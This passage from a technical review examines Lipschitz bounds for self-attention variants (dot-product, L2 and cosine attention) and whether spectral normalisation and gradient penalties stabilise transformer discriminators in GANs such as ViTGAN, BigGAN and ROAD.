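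Every weight matrix in this example is the number 1, whose spectral norm is already 1, so spectral normalisation would change nothing. With larger matrices, spectral normalisation still doesn't make self-attention Lipschitz, because it never turns a nonzero matrix into zero and Kim and colleagues' theorem covers all nonzero weights. They also showed that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't make it Lipschitz.

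The steep region is narrow, however. Once the first token reaches 0.1, nearly all its attention is on the token at 100, and the slope has dropped below 0.5. A bound over all inputs has to cover such regions even if no real or generated sample falls in one. A gradient penalty acts only at sampled points, so it can miss them.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a discriminator never sees unbounded inputs. On a bounded set of inputs, attention does have a finite constant, and the practical question is how large it is. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, gave a bound for one attention head when each of the $n$ tokens lies within a distance $R$ of zero:

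$$\text{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\;\sigma(W_V)\,\sqrt{\sigma(A)^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_K}}$$

For large tokens, this bound grows like $R^2\sqrt{n}$. The survey by Luo and colleagues also lists a looser bound, which grows with the square of the sequence length. For masked attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, the same formula holds with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$.

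If spectral normalisation gives $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ a spectral norm of 1, then $\sigma(A) \le 1/\sqrt{d_K}$, and the bound depends only on the token size, the number of tokens and the size of the head. The 32-by-32 image from the first section can be cut into 64 patches of 48 numbers. With pixels scaled to lie between −1 and 1, each patch has length at most $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$, and a normalised embedding layer cannot lengthen it if we ignore the position vectors. For a head with $d_K = 64$, the bound is then about 167, compared with a constant of 1 for a spectrally normalised linear layer.

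The bound is larger in deeper blocks because residual connections let the tokens grow. Attention outputs are averages of value vectors, so with normalised weights they are at most as long as the longest input token, and adding them to the input can double the maximum token length. A feed-forward layer with normalised weights, ReLU and no biases can double it again. After one block $R$ may be four times larger, which raises the bound for the next attention head to about 2,670.

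Castin and colleagues showed that the growth with $\sqrt{n}$ is real for moderate sequence lengths. Their worst inputs consist of one token at one point and all the others together at another. A second bound doesn't depend on the sequence length at all, but it grows exponentially with $R^2$:

$$\text{Lip} \le \sigma(W_V)\,\big(1 + 3\,\sigma(A)R^2\big)\,e^{2\sigma(A)R^2}$$

For the first attention layer in the image example, this bound is about 3.1 million. It would be tighter than the first bound only for sequences longer than about 22 billion tokens.

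Self-attention is less steep at typical inputs than at the worst ones. Castin and colleagues proved that for almost every sequence of tokens, if the sequence is scaled up without limit, the slope eventually stops depending on $R$ and is at most $\sigma(W_V)\sqrt{n}$. Each token then puts all its attention on a single token, which may be itself, so small changes to the input no longer shift the attention weights. The exceptions include sequences with a token at exactly zero, as in the three-token example.

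They also measured the slope directly in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, by applying power iteration to the derivative of individual attention layers. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the slope grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. On inputs they constructed to make it steep, it grew like $\sqrt{n}$. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed $\sqrt{n}$ on real text, apparently because its tokens changed in size as the sequence got longer. Image discriminators usually avoid the problem of varying length because an image of fixed size always gives the same number of tokens.

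The dependence on length also comes partly from how one measures change. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measured the size of an input by its largest token instead of summing over all tokens. Averaging value vectors cannot make the largest one larger, so $n$ drops out of the bound. If $B$ is the largest root-mean-square (RMS) entry of any token and $d$ is the token width, the bound for one head with normalised weights is

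$$1 + \frac{2dB^2}{\sqrt{d_K}}$$

The first term, 1, accounts for changes in the values, and the second for changes in the attention weights. The second term is still quadratic in token size. Converting the result back to the ordinary norm, which is the one that matters for the generator's gradient, can multiply it by up to $\sqrt{n}$.

### Normalisation layers limit token size but are steep near zero

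Most transformers already limit token size through their normalisation layers. RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalisation, leaves the mean alone and divides each token by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each entry and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The output's norm is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest absolute entry of $\gamma$, whatever the size of $x$. Castin and colleagues point out that attention receives normalised tokens whether the network normalises before each attention layer or after each residual connection. The radius $R$ then depends only on the normalisation layer's learned parameters and no longer on depth.

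With $\gamma = 1$ and tokens of width 384, $R$ is about 19.6. For one head with $d_K = 64$, normalised weights and 64 tokens, Castin and colleagues' bound is about 1,330. Emadi's bound is 97 in the largest-token norm, which converts to at most 776 in the ordinary norm.

But these figures describe attention as a function of the normalised tokens. A bound on the slope with respect to the tokens before normalisation must also be multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation layer. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the derivative of layer normalisation is proportional to one over the standard deviation of the token's entries, so it grows without limit as the entries become equal. For a token with two entries, $(h, -h)$, the output is $(1, -1)$ for every positive $h$ and $(-1, 1)$ for every negative one. Moving $h$ from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore moves the output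 1,000 times as far as the input.

Qi and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues and Emadi say that it is. They differ because of $\varepsilon$, which makes the constant finite when it is included in the denominator. Emadi bounds the constant by the largest entry of $|\gamma|$ divided by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 316 for $\gamma = 1$ and the common choice $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Multiplying this by the attention head's bound of 97 gives a bound of about 31,000 for normalisation followed by one head, even though every weight matrix has spectral norm 1.

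Kim and colleagues also considered limiting the inputs of each attention layer by passing them through a sigmoid, and noted that the sigmoid's gradient vanishes when its input is large.

### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues' own solution was to change how attention compares tokens. L2 attention uses the distance between a query and a key in place of their dot product:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i W_Q - x_j W_K\|^2}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right), \qquad W_Q = W_K$$

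Queries and keys must use the same matrix, because the layer is provably not Lipschitz for arbitrary, separate matrices. With a shared matrix, each token is at distance zero from itself, so its own term in the softmax denominator is always 1. When tokens are single numbers and the projection weights are 1, a token at distance $r$ therefore gets an attention weight of at most $e^{-r^2}$. Its contribution to the variance is at most $r^2e^{-r^2}$, which never exceeds 0.37. Distant tokens caused the problem in dot-product attention, but here their attention weight falls much faster than their distance grows.

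In the three-token example, the slope for the token at 0 is 1.42 when $a = 1$, almost exactly 1 when $a = 10$ or $100$, and never more than about 1.65.

For the theorem to hold, each head must also multiply the tokens by $W_Q W_Q^{\top}/\sqrt{d_K}$ before applying $W_V$. This stops a token from being far away in a direction that the distances ignore. The bound for one head, with output matrix $W_O$, is then

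$$\text{Lip} \le \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{d_K}}\,\big(4\phi^{-1}(n-1) + 1\big)\,\sigma(W_Q)^2\,\sigma(W_V)\,\sigma(W_O), \qquad \phi(x) = x\,e^{x+1}$$

The function $\phi^{-1}$ grows slightly more slowly than a logarithm, so the bound grows a little more slowly than $\sqrt{n}\log n$. With normalised weights, 64 tokens and $d_K = 64$, the bound is about 10 and holds for every input. The extra multiplication shrinks the output, which accounts for a factor of 8 in the gap between this bound and the figures for dot-product attention.

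Spectral normalisation does guarantee a Lipschitz bound for this layer, because the bound depends only on the spectral norms, the number of tokens and the head size.

Kim and colleagues tested how these changes affect language modelling by training models to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Replacing dot products with L2 distances made almost no difference to the test loss when the query and key matrices were separate. Sharing one matrix made the loss slightly worse, even when the layer had as many parameters as before. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which forces its Lipschitz constant to be at most 1, raised the loss further. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, the loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.024 for L2 attention with a shared matrix, and 1.079 after dividing by the bound. Dot-product attention failed to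 train beyond ten layers at this learning rate, while both L2 versions trained with 18. The best loss for L2 attention was 1.008 without the division and 1.029 with it, so the version with the division needed twice as many layers as dot-product attention to come close to dot-product attention's best result.

### Cosine attention and LipsFormer

Another repair keeps the dot product but removes the lengths of the vectors. LipsFormer, a transformer for image classification that Qi and colleagues designed, uses scaled cosine attention:

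$$\text{Attention}(X) = \nu\,\text{softmax}\big(\tau\,\hat{Q}\hat{K}^{\top}\big)\hat{V}, \qquad \hat{q}_i = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\|q_i\|^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The keys and values go through the same scaling as the queries. No comparison can be larger than $\tau$ in absolute value, and no output can be longer than $\nu$, however large the tokens are. But dividing by a vector's length is steep when the vector is short, just as in layer normalisation. Qi and colleagues' bound contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and grows with the square of the sequence length:

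$$\text{Lip} \le \frac{2\nu}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\Big(n(n-1)\,\tau\,\sigma(W_K) + (n-1)\,\tau\,\sigma(W_Q) + n\,\sigma(W_V)\Big)$$

For 64 tokens, normalised weights, $\tau = \nu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this bound is about 2.6 million. Part of that size comes from slack in the proof, but the three-token example shows that the factor of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ does not. The slopes below are for the token at 0, with all weights equal to 1.

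| $a$ | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | Cosine attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 316 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 | 316 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 | 316 |

Cosine attention makes the slope independent of how far away the other tokens are, but the slope at a token near zero is large and depends entirely on $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the guarantee. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official LipsFormer code does this.

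LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its Lipschitz constant is close to 1, so it avoids the steepness of layer normalisation when the standard deviation is near zero. The new layer doesn't keep tokens within a fixed radius, as layer normalisation does, but cosine attention doesn't need it to.

LipsFormer's last change is to the residual connections, which compute $x + \alpha f(x)$ instead of $x + f(x)$, with $\alpha$ starting at 0.1 or 0.2. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten layers have a combined bound of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, compared with 1,024 for ordinary residual connections. Qi and colleagues enforce this bound only at the start of training. They say limiting certain scaling parameters could extend it, but their method doesn't stop the weights from growing.

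### A conditional bound for a recent discriminator

A later paper, *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), uses cosine attention in a discriminator and gives its own proof. It trains a generator to produce an image from a text prompt in one step, starting from a model that needs many. The discriminator passes each image through a large frozen image encoder, and small transformer heads score the encoder's tokens. These heads combine spectral normalisation, cosine attention with an upper limit on $\tau$, RMSNorm, and residual branches with small learned scales.

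Li and colleagues proved that such a head is Lipschitz under the following conditions:

- every normalised weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1;
- $\tau$ never exceeds a limit $s_{max}$, and RMSNorm has $\varepsilon > 0$;
- every query and key has a length of at least $\rho > 0$ before the layer scales it to unit length, throughout a convex set of inputs.

Leaving out the part that reads the text prompt, the bound for a head with $L$ blocks is

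$$\Lambda = c_n \prod_{b=1}^{L}\big(1 + \alpha_b\,c_n\,c_{sa}\big)\big(1 + \beta_b\,c_n\,c_{ff}\big), \qquad c_{sa} = \sqrt{n}\left(1 + \frac{s_{max}\sqrt{n}\,\nu}{\rho}\right)$$

RMSNorm has Lipschitz constant $c_n$, attention has $c_{sa}$, and the feed-forward layer has $c_{ff}$, which is at most 1.13. The largest residual scales in block $b$ are $\alpha_b$ and $\beta_b$. Here $\nu$ is the greatest length of a normalised token.

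The third condition is the weak point because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the architecture keeps queries and keys longer than $\rho$, and the bound goes to infinity as $\rho$ goes to zero. They also note that spectral normalisation is only approximate in practice, and that the residual scales and RMSNorm weights can grow during training, which raises the bound. The result also covers only the head. The generator learns from the score's slope with respect to the pixels, and bounding that slope would also require bounds for the image encoder and for the random mixing layer between the encoder and the head.

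The residual scales start at $1/L$, which keeps the initial bound below a number that doesn't depend on depth. But for a head with four blocks, 64 tokens of width 384, $s_{max} = \rho = 1$, RMSNorm weights of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the initial bound is still about $10^{30}$. Li and colleagues present the lemma as an account of how each component contributes to the bound, and it is more useful for that than for limiting the slope.

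### Why whole-network bounds are so loose

The figure of $10^{30}$ comes mostly from multiplying worst cases that do not occur together. Suppose one layer stretches vectors by 10 horizontally and by 1 vertically, and the next stretches them by 1 horizontally and by 10 vertically. The product of their constants is 100, but no vector grows by more than a factor of 10. The product rule is exact only when the vector that one layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

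In a transformer, the layers also reach their largest slopes at different inputs. RMSNorm does so only at tokens close to zero, and attention only for particular arrangements of tokens. The product rule assumes that every layer reaches its largest slope on the same image. The resulting overestimate compounds from block to block, so a deep network can have a huge bound but a modest actual slope.

### Training under an enforced bound

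Newhouse and colleagues tested how well transformers perform when training keeps their bound below a chosen value. They removed every component without a finite constant, including layer normalisation, and made two changes that keep the bound from growing. For a network with $N$ residual layers, each one computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x)$$

which has constant 1 if the block does. Attention divides its comparisons by $d_K$ instead of $\sqrt{d_K}$. With this scaling and a further factor of 1/3, attention has a constant of at most 1 in the largest-token norm, as long as the weights have norm 1 and no token has an RMS entry above 1.

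They also limited the norm of each weight matrix to $\sigma_{max}$ after every training step, using either spectral normalisation or a "soft cap" that mainly shrinks the largest stretching factors. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, and found that it performed better at a given bound than AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

The constraint reduced performance only slightly at small scale. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

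The larger test used 145-million-parameter models that predict the next token of internet text. The upper bounds below use the largest-token norm.

| Model | $\sigma_{max}$ | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
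| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |

Keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy by almost half relative to the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. When $\sigma_{max}$ is above 1, the RMS of a token's entries can exceed 1, so the two architectural changes no longer stop the bound from multiplying with depth.

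The model with the $10^{264}$ bound had a largest activation of 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, about 900 times smaller than the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's true Lipschitz constant is far below the bound. The same architecture without weight limits diverged during training. Limiting the weight norms therefore stabilised training even though the proven bound was too large to be useful, at least in a network without layer normalisation.

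These were language models. A discriminator may tolerate a tighter bound, because its output, a single score, is easier to produce. It also can't use a loose bound, because the generator learns from the gradient of that score. Dividing any network's output by its bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz, and doing this to a classifier doesn't change the predicted class. But if a discriminator had a bound of $10^{264}$ and a true constant of 1,000, dividing by the bound would leave its score with a slope of at most $10^{-261}$, and the generator would receive practically no gradient.

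## Does spectral normalisation stabilise transformer discriminators?

Spectral normalisation (SN) has not reliably stabilised transformer discriminators by itself. In the most detailed ablation, scaling every weight matrix to a norm of 1 slowed training. Holding each matrix at its initial norm worked better, even though it gives a looser Lipschitz bound. Later designs combine SN with changes to the attention layers and residual connections, and the available comparisons do not show how much SN contributes.

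### Attention in convolutional discriminators

Self-attention was first used in discriminators as a single layer in a convolutional network with SN throughout, where it caused no problems. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured a best FID of 22.96 without attention and 18.28 with an attention layer on 32-by-32 feature maps. Replacing that layer with a residual block of the same size raised FID to 27.33. On 8-by-8 maps, the residual block made training unstable.

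However, with SN on the discriminator alone and one discriminator step per generator step, mode collapse set in within about 10,000 iterations. Zhang and colleagues seem to have run this test without attention, so attention probably did not cause the failure. Adding SN to the generator prevented the early collapse, but quality still declined later. When they also gave the discriminator a learning rate four times the generator's, they saw no significant decline in a million iterations.

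Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) scaled this design up to make BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048 images, widened both networks and kept SN in both. The Inception Score, an older measure than FID that uses the same kind of classifier, rose from 52.5 to about 99. It is higher when the classifier classifies each image with high confidence and the images cover many classes.

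But the full model's training collapsed after about 165,000 iterations, whereas models with batches of up to 1,024 images had run for a million. Brock and colleagues took their scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse.

SN held the norm of each layer near 1 throughout training. Brock and colleagues looked for warning signs of collapse by tracking the norms of the raw weight matrices, before SN rescales them. In the generator, the norms of a few layers grew throughout training and exploded when it collapsed. Penalising or capping these norms stopped the explosion but did not prevent the collapse. In the discriminator, the norms were noisy and grew gradually, then jumped at the collapse.

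At the recommended strength of 10, the R1 penalty kept training stable but reduced the Inception Score by 45%. At 1, the lowest strength that prevented sudden collapse, it still reduced the score by 20%. From a score of 99, these reductions would leave about 55 and 79, so the stronger penalty would cancel nearly all the gain from scaling up. Brock and colleagues got better results by letting the models collapse and using checkpoints saved beforehand.

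The BigGAN paper did not trace the collapse to attention. One possible cause was memorisation, because the discriminator classified more than 98% of its training images correctly but only 50–55% of validation images, no better than guessing. A discriminator with a limited slope can still memorise images if they are far enough apart for its score to change between them. On a dataset of 292 million images, where memorising is harder, BigGAN stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations.

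### ViTGAN and its ablation

BigGAN's discriminator was still mostly convolutional. *ViTGAN* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2021) builds both the generator and the discriminator from the Vision Transformer (ViT), a transformer designed to classify images. For the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, the discriminator has four blocks, six attention heads and tokens of width 384. It cuts each image into 64 patches, adds a learned summary token, and computes the score from that token after the last block. The patches can overlap slightly, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise details tied to one grid.

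A plain ViT discriminator made training highly unstable. Late in training, the gradients that update the discriminator began to spike, and neither R1 nor spectral normalisation stopped this. A GAN with a plain ViT discriminator, R1 and a simpler generator reached an FID of 12.7 on CIFAR-10. It failed on bedroom photographs, with an FID of 218.1, compared with 3.25 for the convolutional StyleGAN2.

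Lee and colleagues made two changes to limit the discriminator's slope. They replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention, using the same matrix for queries and keys. They also replaced SN with improved spectral normalisation (ISN), which multiplies each normalised matrix by the spectral norm that it had at initialisation:

$$\bar{W}_{\text{ISN}} = \sigma(W_{\text{init}})\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

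If a matrix starts with a norm of 2 and its raw norm later grows to 5, SN divides the matrix by 5, and ISN then multiplies the result by 2.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 tested both changes. These are the FIDs with data augmentation, which randomly shifts, recolours and cuts holes in the images that the discriminator scores:

| Normalisation | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| SN | 10.2 | 168 |
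| ISN | 8.51 | 8.36 |

With R1 and overlapping patches, FID was 13.1. Without augmentation, spectral normalisation gave an FID of 121 and R1 failed outright. The full ViTGAN in the published version reached 4.92, slightly better than the 5.60 that Lee and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 with the same augmentation.

These discriminators were also regularised by a penalty on any change in the score when an augmentation changes the image. The penalty softly limits how steeply the score changes in the directions in which augmentation moves an image. Removing it from an early version of ViTGAN raised FID from 6.66 to 8.84. That is a larger change than the one from SN to ISN with dot-product attention, so the ablation comparing SN with ISN does not show how well either works without the penalty.

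### Why a norm of 1 may be too small

Lee and colleagues found that training with SN progressed very slowly. They suggest the cause may be rank collapse, in which all tokens become nearly identical as they pass through the network. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) that this happens in deep stacks of attention layers without residual connections, under a condition on the size of the weights.

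The process speeds itself up. Suppose all tokens equal one common vector plus small differences of size $r$. The softmax ignores anything that shifts all of a token's comparisons equally, and any remaining part that is the same for every query gives every token the same attention weights. The weights can differ between tokens only through products of two small differences, one from the query and one from the key. When those weights average value vectors that themselves differ by about $r$, the outputs of different tokens differ only by about $r^3$. For one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, the bound is

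$$r_{\text{new}} \le c\,r^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H\lambda}{\sqrt{d_K}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feed-forward layer, and $\beta$ bounds the combined size of the query, key, value and output matrices of any head. If $r = 0.5$, the bound stays at 0.5 in every layer when $c = 4$, but when $c = 1$ it falls to 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 over the next three layers. Layer normalisation does not help, because rescaling and shifting the tokens cannot raise the rank of the token matrix.

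SN makes $c$ much smaller. Matrices are commonly initialised with random entries whose variance is one over the number of inputs, which gives a large square matrix a spectral norm of about 2. ViTGAN's feed-forward layers widen each token from 384 to 1,536 numbers and then narrow it again, so under this initialisation their two matrices would have norms of about 3 and 1.5. SN would halve the query, key, value and output matrices and shrink the feed-forward layer by a factor of 4.5, making $c$ smaller by a factor of $2^4 \times 4.5 = 72$. ISN would leave $c$ unchanged, because multiplying by the initial norm restores the initial matrix exactly.

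The same calculation suggests that SN makes attention less selective. If the tokens have passed through layer normalisation, a query's attention scores for different keys initially have a standard deviation of about 1. A key that scores one standard deviation above average then gets 2.7 times the attention of a key with an average score. Halving the query and key matrices divides the scores by 4 and lowers this ratio to 1.3, so each token receives close to a plain average of all the tokens.

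But ViTGAN's discriminator has residual connections, which Dong and colleagues found do the most to prevent rank collapse. With these connections, a network of any depth can keep its tokens as different as they were at the start, even if its weights are very small. For example, if every value matrix is zero, each attention layer passes its input on unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that rank collapse caused the slow training with SN.

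Weak attention layers could also slow training without making the tokens identical. The summary token starts out the same for every image, and information about the image reaches it only through attention. Under the initialisation above, SN shrinks the output of each attention layer to about a quarter of its size. The summary token, and therefore the score, would then vary less between images. This explanation fits the architecture but would need its own experiment, such as measuring how much the tokens differ at each layer under SN and ISN.

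Larger norms also have drawbacks. Dong and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer with a larger Lipschitz constant makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input, and may make optimisation harder by raising the variance of the gradients. ISN allows the norms to keep their initial size but stops them from growing.

### Better results with a looser bound

ISN loosens the Lipschitz bound whenever the initial norms are above 1, although Lee and colleagues present it as a way to strengthen Lipschitz continuity. With the norms given earlier and an activation function whose slope is at most 1, each feed-forward layer with its residual connection has a bound of 5.5 under ISN and 2 under SN. Over four blocks, the feed-forward layers alone contribute a factor of about 915 under ISN and 16 under SN, ignoring layer normalisation.

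FID nevertheless improved with the looser normalisation for both kinds of attention. Switching from dot-product to L2 attention, which should have brought the discriminator closer to a provable bound, barely changed FID under ISN but made it much worse under SN. L2 attention with SN had the tightest theoretical limits of the four combinations and by far the worst FID. In this experiment, the size of the norm mattered more than whether the attention layer had a provable bound.

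ViTGAN's L2 attention also omits the multiplication by $W_QW_Q^{\top}/\sqrt{d_K}$ that Kim and colleagues' proof requires. Each head projects tokens of width 384 down to 64 numbers, so at least 320 directions have no effect on the distances it computes. Large differences between tokens in those directions can make the layer arbitrarily steep. Layer normalisation limits these differences but is itself steep near zero.

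The ablation doesn't show which property of ISN helps. ISN raises the norms above 1 and also makes them vary with matrix shape. Setting every norm to 2, or learning one multiplier for each normalised matrix, would separate these effects.

A discriminator can also avoid attention's Lipschitz problem by not using attention. In another comparison, Lee and colleagues replaced self-attention with a small network that mixes the patches using fixed weights. FID rose from 1.94 to 2.33 with the replacement in the discriminator and to 2.86 with it in the generator. Fixed mixing weights satisfy the assumptions behind SN, so replacing attention in the discriminator could give a provable bound with a fairly small loss of image quality, at least on that benchmark.

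### Limiting attention without spectral normalisation

GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with a billion parameters, limits attention by means other than spectral normalisation. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) started from StyleGAN2 and found that simply adding attention layers often made training collapse. They say this is "possibly" because dot-product attention is not Lipschitz, citing Kim and colleagues' proof.

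Their remedy combined L2 attention using a shared query and key matrix, a smaller contribution from the attention layers to the residual sum, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. They also scaled the query-key comparisons to roughly follow a standard normal distribution at initialisation. This keeps attention about as selective as in an ordinary transformer at the start of training, whereas SN can make it more uniform.

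In the ablation, adding attention in this form lowered FID from 28.11 to 23.87. It also raised the parameter count from 26 million to 59 million, but size alone probably does not explain the gain, because making the original StyleGAN2 5.7 times larger had worsened its FID from 29.91 to 34.07. The ablation shows that attention works with all the precautions in place, but it does not test the Lipschitz explanation because it does not include dot-product attention with the other precautions.

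A later design also scales down each block's output. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) describes a GAN that is built entirely from transformer blocks and works on compressed versions of images instead of pixels. Its discriminator uses LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors. Such factors usually start small, so the blocks change the tokens only slightly at first.

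### ROAD's comparison of discriminator heads

The most direct recent comparison comes from ROAD, the one-step image generator whose conditional Lipschitz bound appeared in the previous section. Li and colleagues initialised it from SDXL, an image model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained it with only an adversarial loss.

The discriminator takes tokens from four depths of its frozen image encoder, DINOv3. Fixed random layers mix the tokens so that the discriminator cannot rely on a few dominant features. A separate trainable head for each depth then scores every token. The loss treats each token's score as a separate prediction of whether the image is real, and averages the results.

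Li and colleagues compared several kinds of head in this system. All the runs used a form of R1 that penalises the gradient of the average score. FID compares 10,000 generated images with real photographs.

| Head | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 24.8 million | 19.02 |
| Deeper convolutional | 54.8 million | 21.52 |
| Plain transformer | 54.4 million | collapsed |
| ViTGAN-style | 54.3 million | 15.40 |
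| SN, clamped cosine attention and scaled residuals | 54.3 million | 14.54 |

The larger heads are almost equal in size, so the differences between them must come from their design. The plain transformer collapsed even with R1, while both transformers with some form of Lipschitz control beat the convolutional heads. This is good evidence that a transformer head in this system needs control beyond R1, and that it can be worth using once it trains.

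The comparison does not show which control is responsible. The three controls in Li and colleagues' own head can be combined in eight ways, but the comparison covers only two, no controls and all three controls. Any one control might be enough, or SN might contribute nothing.

The ViTGAN-style head does not answer the question either. Li and colleagues write that ViTGAN uses spectral normalisation only to initialise its weights, but Lee and colleagues' published rule rescales the weights throughout training. If the head in the comparison followed Li and colleagues' description, its weight norms could grow freely, so its FID of 15.40 does not measure how well ISN works.

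The heads may also have differed in how they used the text prompt. The ViTGAN-style head had a CLIP score of 0.319, which measures how well images match their prompts. Li and colleagues' own design scored 0.320 when its head received no text, and 0.331 when its tokens could attend to individual words. The 0.86 FID gap between the two transformer heads is therefore weak evidence that one kind of Lipschitz control is better than the other.

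### What spectral normalisation can do in such a head

SN has less influence on attention in ROAD's head than in ViTGAN's. Cosine attention does not depend on the lengths of queries and keys, so dividing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by a positive number does not change the attention weights. SN can still affect the size of the values, the feed-forward layers and the final score, but the temperature $\tau$ that multiplies the cosine similarities limits how selective attention can be.

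In ROAD, $\tau$ starts at 10 and cannot exceed 100. This limit provides the finite bound on $\tau$ used in the proof, but at $\tau = 100$, comparisons range from −100 to 100, and the softmax can still put practically all of a token's attention on one other token.

This may explain why a norm of 1 does less harm in ROAD than in ViTGAN. The temperature can keep attention selective however small SN makes the queries and keys. ROAD's heads also have only one to four blocks, and they start from features computed by a trained encoder. Each token contributes its own score, so the discriminator doesn't depend on a summary token to collect information about the image.

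SN does not always improve a head on frozen features. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) also describes a one-step generator, with a discriminator that applies a small feed-forward head to the features of a frozen diffusion transformer. Replacing the head's ordinary linear layers and layer normalisation with spectrally normalised layers slowed convergence and worsened the final FID. The slow convergence resembles what Lee and colleagues saw in ViTGAN, even though the trainable part of this discriminator contains no attention. But the change also removed layer normalisation, so SN may not be the only cause. In the same project, a heavier head that began as a copy of one of the diffusion model's transformer blocks was unstable to train.

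Cosine attention may help for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. *QUEST* (2026) reports that an ordinary ViT image classifier with standard attention crashed after about 20,000 iterations. Before the crash, the largest query-key comparisons grew rapidly, as did the lengths of the queries and keys. Classifiers with normalised attention did not crash, and normalising only one side of the comparison was enough to keep training stable. These crashes cannot come from the adversarial game, because a classifier has no generator to compete with. The plain transformer head in ROAD could have collapsed for the same reason. If so, cosine attention might have been enough to prevent the collapse without limiting the slope of the score with respect to the image.

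Even with all three controls and R1, ROAD's training did not stay stable. FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed random mixing layers, because the generator and discriminator adapt to one mixture of features. Replacing these layers with new random ones every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08 and stopped it from getting worse late in training. Two standard kinds of data augmentation, which usually help when a discriminator memorises its training images, only improved the best FID to 14.46 and 14.38 and did not prevent the late worsening.

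## Do gradient penalties stabilise transformer discriminators?

Gradient penalties make transformer discriminators more stable, but often not stable enough alone. An 8-billion-parameter discriminator collapsed quickly without a penalty, but several smaller discriminators collapsed or diverged even with a penalty. The discriminators that train well combine a penalty with something else, such as a pretrained starting point, normalised attention or an extra loss for the generator.

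Results for the R1 gradient penalty appear to conflict. In ViTGAN's experiments on CIFAR-10, R1 gave an FID of 13.1 with data augmentation but failed without it, and it did not stop the gradient spikes of a plain ViT discriminator. Yet several much larger transformer discriminators have since trained with R1 or a close variant. Both results can hold, because a penalty can be necessary in one system and insufficient in another.

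In *TransGAN*, Jiang, Chang and Wang (2021) used the WGAN-GP penalty to train an early GAN made only of transformers, and reported an FID of 9.26 on CIFAR-10. They also relied on heavy data augmentation, and Li and colleagues note that the discriminator takes in patches of several sizes. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* argues that early transformer GANs were often hard to scale up because they departed so far from plain transformers and needed such careful tuning. TransGAN is evidence that a gradient penalty can work with a pure transformer discriminator on small images, but it does not isolate the penalty's contribution.

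### Why exact R1 is hard to compute at scale

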